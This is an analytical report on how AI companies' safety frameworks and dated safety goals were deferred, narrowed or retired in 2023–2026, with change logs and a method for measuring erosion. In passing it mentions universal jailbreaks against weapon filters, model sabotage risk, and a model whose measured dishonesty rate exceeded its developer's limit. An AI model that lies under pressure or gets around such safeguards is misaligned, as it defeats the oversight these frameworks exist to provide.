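# How safety readiness criteria erode through many small deferrals

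## Safety readiness criteria and the ways they are deferred

A safety readiness criterion is a stated condition that an organization must meet before a risky activity may start or continue. Space agencies set such conditions for launches, and drug regulators set them for the sale of new medicines. Since 2023, AI companies have set them for their own most capable models. A company may require a model to pass certain tests before release, or require its own computer systems to reach a specified level of security by a set date. A gate is a decision point at which work stops unless the organization has met its readiness criteria.

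A safety readiness criterion can lose its force without anyone abolishing it. A team gets two more weeks to meet it, a manager exempts one release, and a year later a committee redrafts wording it finds unclear. Each of these is a deferral, a decision that lets work proceed now while the organization meets the criterion later, in part, or in another form. Many deferrals are sensible. Erosion is the cumulative weakening of the criterion, measured against its original wording and date. It can go far before anyone objects, because the person approving a deferral tends to compare it with the most recent arrangement, and nobody has to approve the cumulative change.

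### A gate and a milestone

AI companies publish most of their criteria in safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger requirements under the framework. A common one is the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Thresholds let a company make if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a named safeguard, or to stop, if a model crosses a named threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a very general one, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of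 catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers write the thresholds they must meet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement before the company deploys a covered model. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can order deeper studies before it judges whether the model has "High" capability. In biology, High means that the model gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. If the model has High capability,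 the panel examines whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The panel then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. For a higher level, "Critical", OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

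The consequence attached to this gate is clear, but the test is loosely defined. The scores trigger an inquiry, the panel decides the outcome by what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and no numerical threshold defines "sufficiently".

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of superseded safety goals, includes a security milestone that had a clear deadline but that no model release had to wait for. In April 2026, Anthropic set out to explore how its main workflows would look under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1, due on May 15, 2026, was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anyone with access to the company's files could check whether the inventory existed on that day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals",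 and says the company will publicly grade its progress on them. They are linked to risky activity only by an expectation. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of current goals, Anthropic (2026) expects to have accomplished most of them by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams. A milestone of this kind is therefore a readiness criterion only in a loose sense. Missing the date would cause the company some embarrassment, but the text specifies no other consequence.

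### The forms of deferral

People can defer a criterion by changing any of its parts: its date, the range of cases it covers, the threshold that triggers it, the evidence that counts as meeting it, or the rule that work must stop. The examples below all come from Anthropic because of its record-keeping. Besides the archive of goals, it maintains a public history of its policy versions, with a stated reason for most changes (Anthropic, 2026). A company that kept fewer records would supply fewer examples, regardless of how often it deferred its criteria.

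| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A later date | In May 2026 Anthropic moved Phase 1 of its security prototype from May 15 to September 30. |
| A narrower scope | In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security standard must stop; before, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. |
| A redefined threshold | In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can replicate on their own, which had triggered stronger safeguards automatically, into a checkpoint that triggers more testing and faster preparation. |
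| Weaker evidence in place of stronger | In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that such findings now rest on assessments "more subjective than we would like". |
| A waiver | Anthropic provided that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete. |
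| A goal retired | In October 2026 Anthropic withdrew a goal on checking its training data and models against Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, 18 days after the target date. |
| A goal declared met | On the same day Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the security prototype, though it had not focused on the physical controls. |

Some deferrals are much easier to notice than others. A postponed date is easy to spot. A decision to accept weaker evidence leaves the wording of the rule unchanged, so comparing policy texts would not reveal it. The public knows about the Opus 4.6 case because Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. The company also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to rely on the subjective assessments alone.

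A waiver is a recorded permission to proceed although the organization has not met a requirement. Its advantage over the other forms is that the requirement stays in force and there is a record of who set it aside. If the company redefines the threshold instead, it no longer needs a waiver. The waiver in the table is unusual because Anthropic announced it in advance and expected to grant it routinely. Anthropic required staff to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time", and later risk reports were to examine the decisions. How much protection these conditions give depends on how long a "reasonable" period turns out to be.

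A goal can also be declared met without a deferral. Anthropic had promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match the combined findings of outside bounty hunters. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system had equaled or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons filters. The claim that the goal was met is easy to accept because Anthropic had named the comparison with bounty hunters when it set the goal.

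### Erosion and justified revision

A criterion may deserve to change because its drafters wrote it badly. Anthropic first promised to update its public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", a phrase that could cover almost anything. In July 2026 it tied the 90 days to the deployment of models trained on a new version. A criterion may also deserve to change because the organization has learned something. Anthropic stopped routine oversight of a sample of its training data after the process had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. But an organization may also change a criterion because meeting it has become inconvenient. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its roadmap, where it promises to try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

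The text alone often does not show which of these happened. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the old definition of the interval was ambiguous and that a longer one would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The changelog added that the short cycle had pushed teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. These reasons may well be true, but a company that merely found the quarterly deadline a burden could have published the same words and adopted the same rule, under which finishing three days after the three-month mark was no longer a breach.

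An outsider can't tell the cases apart from the policy alone. It would help to know whether anyone had proposed the longer interval before the company missed the shorter one, and whether the evaluations became more thorough once staff had the extra time. It also matters whether the company tightened the test when it relaxed the date.

A company can also weaken its commitments without weakening its current safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing protections. The safeguards around current models therefore did not erode, but what the company had bound itself to do about future models changed a great deal. Anyone who speaks of erosion has to say whether they mean the safeguards or the commitments.

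### How to measure erosion

A plain log is enough to make the question tractable. It has five steps:

1. Keep the original baseline, which is the first approved version of a requirement, date or cost, as the standard of comparison after every later revision.
2. Log every change with its date, working from the full texts.
3. Record the direction of the change against the baseline: looser, tighter or unclear.
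4. Record the reason that the organization gave.
5. Note whether the gated activity went ahead in the meantime.

The security prototype shows why the baseline matters. In July 2026 Anthropic corrected a typing error on its roadmap, changing the Phase 1 deadline from September 15 to September 30, the goal set in May. The corrected date was 15 days later than the mistaken one, the same as the May goal, and 138 days later than the first approved date, May 15. Only the last comparison measures the deferral. In the log, the change would be marked as looser, along with Anthropic's reason that it had moved the resources to a broader program of security improvements, which it expected to bring more safety. The entry for the fifth step would be blank because nothing depended on meeting the milestone.

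Full texts are necessary because summaries leave things out. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each further safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The summary on its version page mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but not the dropped promise. A critical newsletter article, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, discussed the dropped promise. Obsolete later corrected the article to note that a marked-up comparison linked from the version page did cover the change.

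Whether a change loosens or tightens a criterion is sometimes a matter of judgment. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, quoted in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after it had applied its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI removed the "medium" level and instead required that risk be sufficiently minimized. Some models might pass one test and fail the other, but the wording doesn't show which, so the log should record the direction of this change as "unclear". The log must also include tightened rules, because counting only loosened ones would make erosion appear everywhere. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, meaning that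 a model acts as its developers intend.

The last step is to separate a delay in the safeguard from a delay in the work. If a company needs three more months to build a protection, the criterion has worked only if the company also holds the model back for those three months. Real cases fall between a full delay and none. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that when the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused those activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28 after new safety requirements were in place. A yes-or-no entry would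 misdescribe this, so the log has to record which activities stopped and for how long.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

The AI companies' own documents are the most direct evidence of how AI safety criteria change, but they cover barely three years and a handful of firms, and the organizations whose conduct is in question wrote most of them. Records of weapons, rail and drug programs go back further and include both projects that ended well and projects that ended badly. They can therefore show how often dates slip and by how much, but they are weaker evidence of why dates slip.

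Experimenters can isolate a cause, because they can give one group a deadline or a penalty and withhold it from another. But the settings are artificial. A volunteer who decides whether to spend a few more dollars on a failing imaginary project resembles a company board in some respects and not in others, and the experiment cannot show which respects matter. Formal models are even more abstract. A theorist can prove that small deferrals will add up under stated assumptions, but someone must still check whether any organization meets those assumptions.

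Accident investigations provide detail that the other methods lack. Investigators can reconstruct who knew what on which day, as they did for the waivers on the O-ring seals that failed in the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. But they start work only after a disaster, so they don't examine waivers that led to no accident, even when the reasoning behind them was similar. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these inquiries how often a waiver ends in harm.

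## How AI companies' safety policies changed in text and in practice

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety framework, so its current policy is the easiest to compare with its original version. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. Eight more followed, and on December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July 8, as current. Over those three years, the company loosened many of its requirements for future models and gave up its commitment to pause. It also began to publish far more about the risks of its existing models.

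### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the 2023 policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place, the company was to pause until the next set was ready. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood such models better. It promised to define the tests for each further level by the time it had models at the level below. Without that promise, the company would at some point have had no test to determine when to pause.

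The first major revision, in October 2024, changed what counted as evidence. Staff had previously run tests specified in advance, but now they had to make a positive case that a model was still far from each capability threshold. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It would be hard to call this change simply looser or tighter, because it moved the burden of proof onto the people who wanted to proceed but no longer required the company to commit to a test before seeing the model.

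Other changes in the same revision more clearly loosened or tightened the policy. Anthropic dropped a required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, between the models it tested and the threshold, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. It also removed from the ASL-2 security standard a commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development and by requiring written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

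Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the policy. Besides the evaluations that finished three days late, it reported three other shortfalls. Staff had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, nobody had explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It addressed three of them partly by changing the policy's wording: it lengthened the interval, clarified when to update the policy, and replaced the margin with informal estimates. For the missing techniques, it left the text alone and tracked compliance better. Some of the new wording was probably an improvement, but it also meant fewer breaches on paper even if staff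 worked as before.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The new promise is weaker because a company can reconsider a list without writing any new tests. The original promise would have come due within about two months, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

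Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger from weapons-related abilities comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from one of the few employees able to steal it. For automated research, the company considered sabotage by the model itself the main danger. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, and made it only in the month when the standard first applied to a model.

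### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment to hold back dangerous models. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and divided Anthropic's safeguards into two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. GovAI points out that protection against model theft by state-level attackers now appears only among the recommendations. In the log's terms, Anthropic retired the rule that work must stop. It did so before any of its models had reached the higher levels, so no activity breached the old rule.

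The old commitment had always included an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause to apply whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

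Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now begins from weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out three cases:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
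- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two cases are real if-then commitments that include a pause. However, they depend on Anthropic knowing a great deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safety work, and the company concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack this information.

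### What Anthropic added

In return, Anthropic took on new duties to disclose. Besides the roadmap of dated goals, the main one is the Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months, including important models it uses only internally. The company has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger other developers already pose, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

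A report must undergo outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

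In practice, outside review started before the policy required it. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. In the second report, in August, Anthropic disclosed a problem with a safeguard already in use, which a comparison of policy texts could not have revealed. According to a personal blog post on security, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reported a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

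Anthropic loosened some of the new duties within months. In version 3.0 it had promised unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also allowed a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. At the same time, it began to require public disclosure of every redaction, as it had already done in its first report.

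| Date | Change by Anthropic | Form | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluation interval lengthened from three months to six | Later date | Looser |
| October 2024 | Case for safety in place of tests fixed in advance | Different evidence | Unclear |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Addition | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Requirement retired | Looser |
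| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Narrower scope | Looser |
| February 2026 | Commitment to pause removed | Requirement retired | Looser |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports, covering some internal models | Addition | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews | Addition | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer able to cross the AI research threshold | Redefined threshold | Looser |
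| July 2026 | Fewer employees guaranteed the unredacted report | Narrower scope | Looser |

The looser entries in the table mostly concern what Anthropic must do before it proceeds, while the tighter ones mostly concern what it must tell people. Counting the rows is a poor way to judge the overall change, because the commitment to pause mattered more than most of the others put together.

Anthropic has also adopted a safety practice that its scaling policy does not require. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He hopes to formalize such steps over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the arrangement without changing the policy.

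### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated AI research shows how a criterion can change through a series of clarifications. It is meant to identify when AI systems start to dramatically speed up their own development. In 2025 Anthropic had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Version 3.0 of its policy kept only the higher level, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. Dropping the lower level also removed the requirement attached to it, that Anthropic write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

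In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again to specify that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of its researchers. This test is harder to meet because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. The company said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

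The threshold is higher than the word "double" suggests, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A year of doubled progress must match two normal years, so it has to deliver an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), rather than the 18-fold gain a reader might expect. Progress must also be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

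Anthropic gave a reason for each revision, and its reason for the July one is respectable: if AI is merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue without taking off. The company also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, all three changes made in 2026 moved the trigger further away than it was under at least one natural reading of the earlier text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator who publishes under his first name, predicted this general pattern in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

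### The argument over version 3

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, in part because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could meet the higher security levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls its top level of protection for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

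Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, argued that the original design was a mistake. In his view, people who write binding commitments years ahead rarely know enough to choose good ones, and a bad commitment makes it harder to do the right thing later. He accepted that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but he did not see that will. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

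GovAI's researchers were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the third because the first would mean falling behind and the second would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered the loss smaller than it looked. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency, and they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The company could also have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

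Zvi replied more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, which he thought much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. But he insisted that it was a broken promise, because people had relied on it. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound them to the mast. One employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that much of the early text and many staff statements had presented the commitments as firmer than they proved to be, and called this poor judgment. However, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

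Zvi also pointed out that the old escape clause applied when another developer crossed a threshold first, whereas under version 3 Anthropic is willing to be first. The phrase "collective action problem" can hide this difference. He also argued that a promise can have value even if its author would probably break it, because outrage at a breach was the enforcement mechanism. In his view, Anthropic's replacement of commitments with goals means that a future breach would provoke much less outrage.

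I think the disagreement depends mainly on this last point, and the evidence does not settle it. Karnofsky and GovAI are right that a commitment nobody would honor can do harm. But Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build its ASL-3 safeguards, which suggests that the prospect of having to stop had some effect even though the company never had to. Zvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, though no version 3 commitment was cited as the cause.

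Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Whether the strict rule bent the judgments

Anthropic's supporters also defend version 3 by arguing that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to find that no model has crossed it. This claim is partly testable. Karnofsky has written that he felt this pressure, though he does not think it led the company to any unreasonable decisions.

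Anthropic's record under its old policy only loosely fits the claim that safety criteria erode through small deferrals. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the ASL-3 level for weapons, and it activated the safeguards as a precaution, when pressure to defer should have led it to wait. But this was an easy case, because the ASL-3 safeguards were practical to implement. The February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research looks more suspicious, because it relied on subjective assessments. Yet crossing that threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to write its affirmative case about misalignment, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Only the higher levels might have forced a pause, and Anthropic replaced the policy before it had to decide whether a model had reached them.

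In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, just short of its threshold. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the latest rewording took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

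Then, on November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy counts the threshold as met if the company either observes or expects the doubling. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

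Less than nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. This is consistent with the old rule having discouraged such declarations, but there are other possible explanations. AI improved a great deal in those months, and a company that is selling shares has its own legal reasons to disclose risks. The August disagreement suggests that lower stakes do not make a company's judgment neutral. I think the pressure was probably real, but the record does not show it changing a decision. Even if it did, Anthropic could have kept the pause and let someone else decide whether a model had met the threshold.

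### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is well designed on paper, because using it would expose OpenAI to public criticism, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

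Google DeepMind's version was broader. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The framework did not require the company to announce a change. Anthropic's two 2026 lists follow much the same logic.

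Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built the comparison with competitors into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore stay below the threshold, however dangerous it was, if it only matched what a rival's product already made possible. Such a criterion loosens as the rest of the industry advances, without the company having to issue a waiver or announce a change. If several companies use such criteria, each release can also loosen them for the next.

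### Missed dates and disputed releases

The clearest case of a missed deadline is at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, by May 10. It published the final framework on August 20, 102 days late. By then, xAI had taken the risky step of releasing Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

The finished framework set a numerical limit on dishonesty, which is rare. It required models to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will assert things that contradict its own beliefs. A precise limit makes a breach easy to spot, but this one allowed a lot of lying. Within days, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported dishonesty rate above the limit. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general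 assistant. That may be a fair point about the risk, but in this report's terms it is an exception for one release, made without changing the rule.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as a model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, but that it was confident it had complied. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability came together with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe the model had. Outsiders can't establish what the drafters intended. When a company doesn't resolve such an ambiguity in advance, it can choose between the two readings when it most wants to release.

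A company can also keep a policy's text unchanged but put less effort into meeting its requirements. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests may well find some problems much faster than people can, but a tester of the earlier GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's framework set no minimum testing time, so the shorter schedule did not break its rules.

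### Legal force and the temptation to promise less

The Midas Project's complaint could have legal consequences because of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That sum is trivial for companies of this size, but a public finding that one of them broke its own safety rules would damage its reputation.

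Critics object that such a law rewards vague frameworks. A company that promises a specific test by a specific date can be penalized for missing it, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures." SB 53 limits the problem by listing topics that every framework must address, but it sets no standard for how demanding the framework must be on each one. A company can also separate its legal duties from its more ambitious policy. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its scaling policy as a voluntary document with its own definition of catastrophic risk. An ordinary reason for this is that the statute's definitions differ from the company's. Anyone tracking erosion now has to follow both documents, and the better-known one may not be the one with legal force.

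The frameworks were already weak before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so most of the shortfall came from criteria that no company met well. Hardly any companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

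These scores measure only documents, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to cover conduct too in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The best overall grade in the Winter 2025 edition was a C+. However, the panel could not inspect the companies' internal work, so it was hard to tell a company that disclosed little from one that did little.

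## Dated safety goals and held-back models in 2026

In 2026, disclosures by AI companies gave outsiders a better view of their conduct. Anthropic kept a public log of its dated safety goals, including the ones it moved or dropped, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they were holding back models.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic set the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on February 19, 2026. The table combines the roadmap with Anthropic's archive and measures every goal from its first date. The two security research projects Anthropic began in April have separate rows because each had its own deadline.

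| Goal | First date | Later date | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Change, with Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | May 11, for a follow-up | Finished March 29; no new goal followed | No successor: other internal processes would drive the work |
| Choice of security research projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Recorded as met on April 2 | None |
| Phase 1 of the security prototype | May 15, 2026 | September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without the planned focus on physical controls | Later date: other security work would bring more safety. Narrower scope: other work took priority |
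| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Recorded as met on July 8 | None |
| Prototype that ties outputs to a specific model | September 30, 2026 | None | Declared met | Broader aim: several methods could serve the purpose |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | None | Retired October 19 | Reworded in July as a clarification; retired while Anthropic reconsiders its alignment goals |
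| Automated search for jailbreaks that matches outside bounty hunters | January 1, 2027 | None | Met October 6, 2026 | Met early |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None | Open | Added in October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None |
| Central monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | None |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | January 15, 2027 | None | Open | Added in October: speed itself could become a risk |
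| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | None | Open | Wider scope: the company is building more of its own data centers |

Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals. It declared six met, one after a postponement, and retired the seventh. Five of the log's twelve entries record something the company completed. The other seven each record something different: a later date, a decision to set no new goal, a reworded promise, a corrected typing error, a wider scope, a retirement, and the addition of the two policy goals.

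The deferrals in this record mostly changed what counted as finishing. Anthropic moved one date, once, but repeated postponement, the most familiar way for a deadline to erode, hardly appears.

The security prototype is the most complicated case. Anthropic postponed Phase 1 ten days before it was due. By then it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, was measuring how much they slowed people's work, and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. This went beyond the inventory and analysis that Phase 1 had required. But the wider project also included physical controls, which Anthropic had given little attention. The company arguably did more than the dated part of the goal required without meeting the whole goal.

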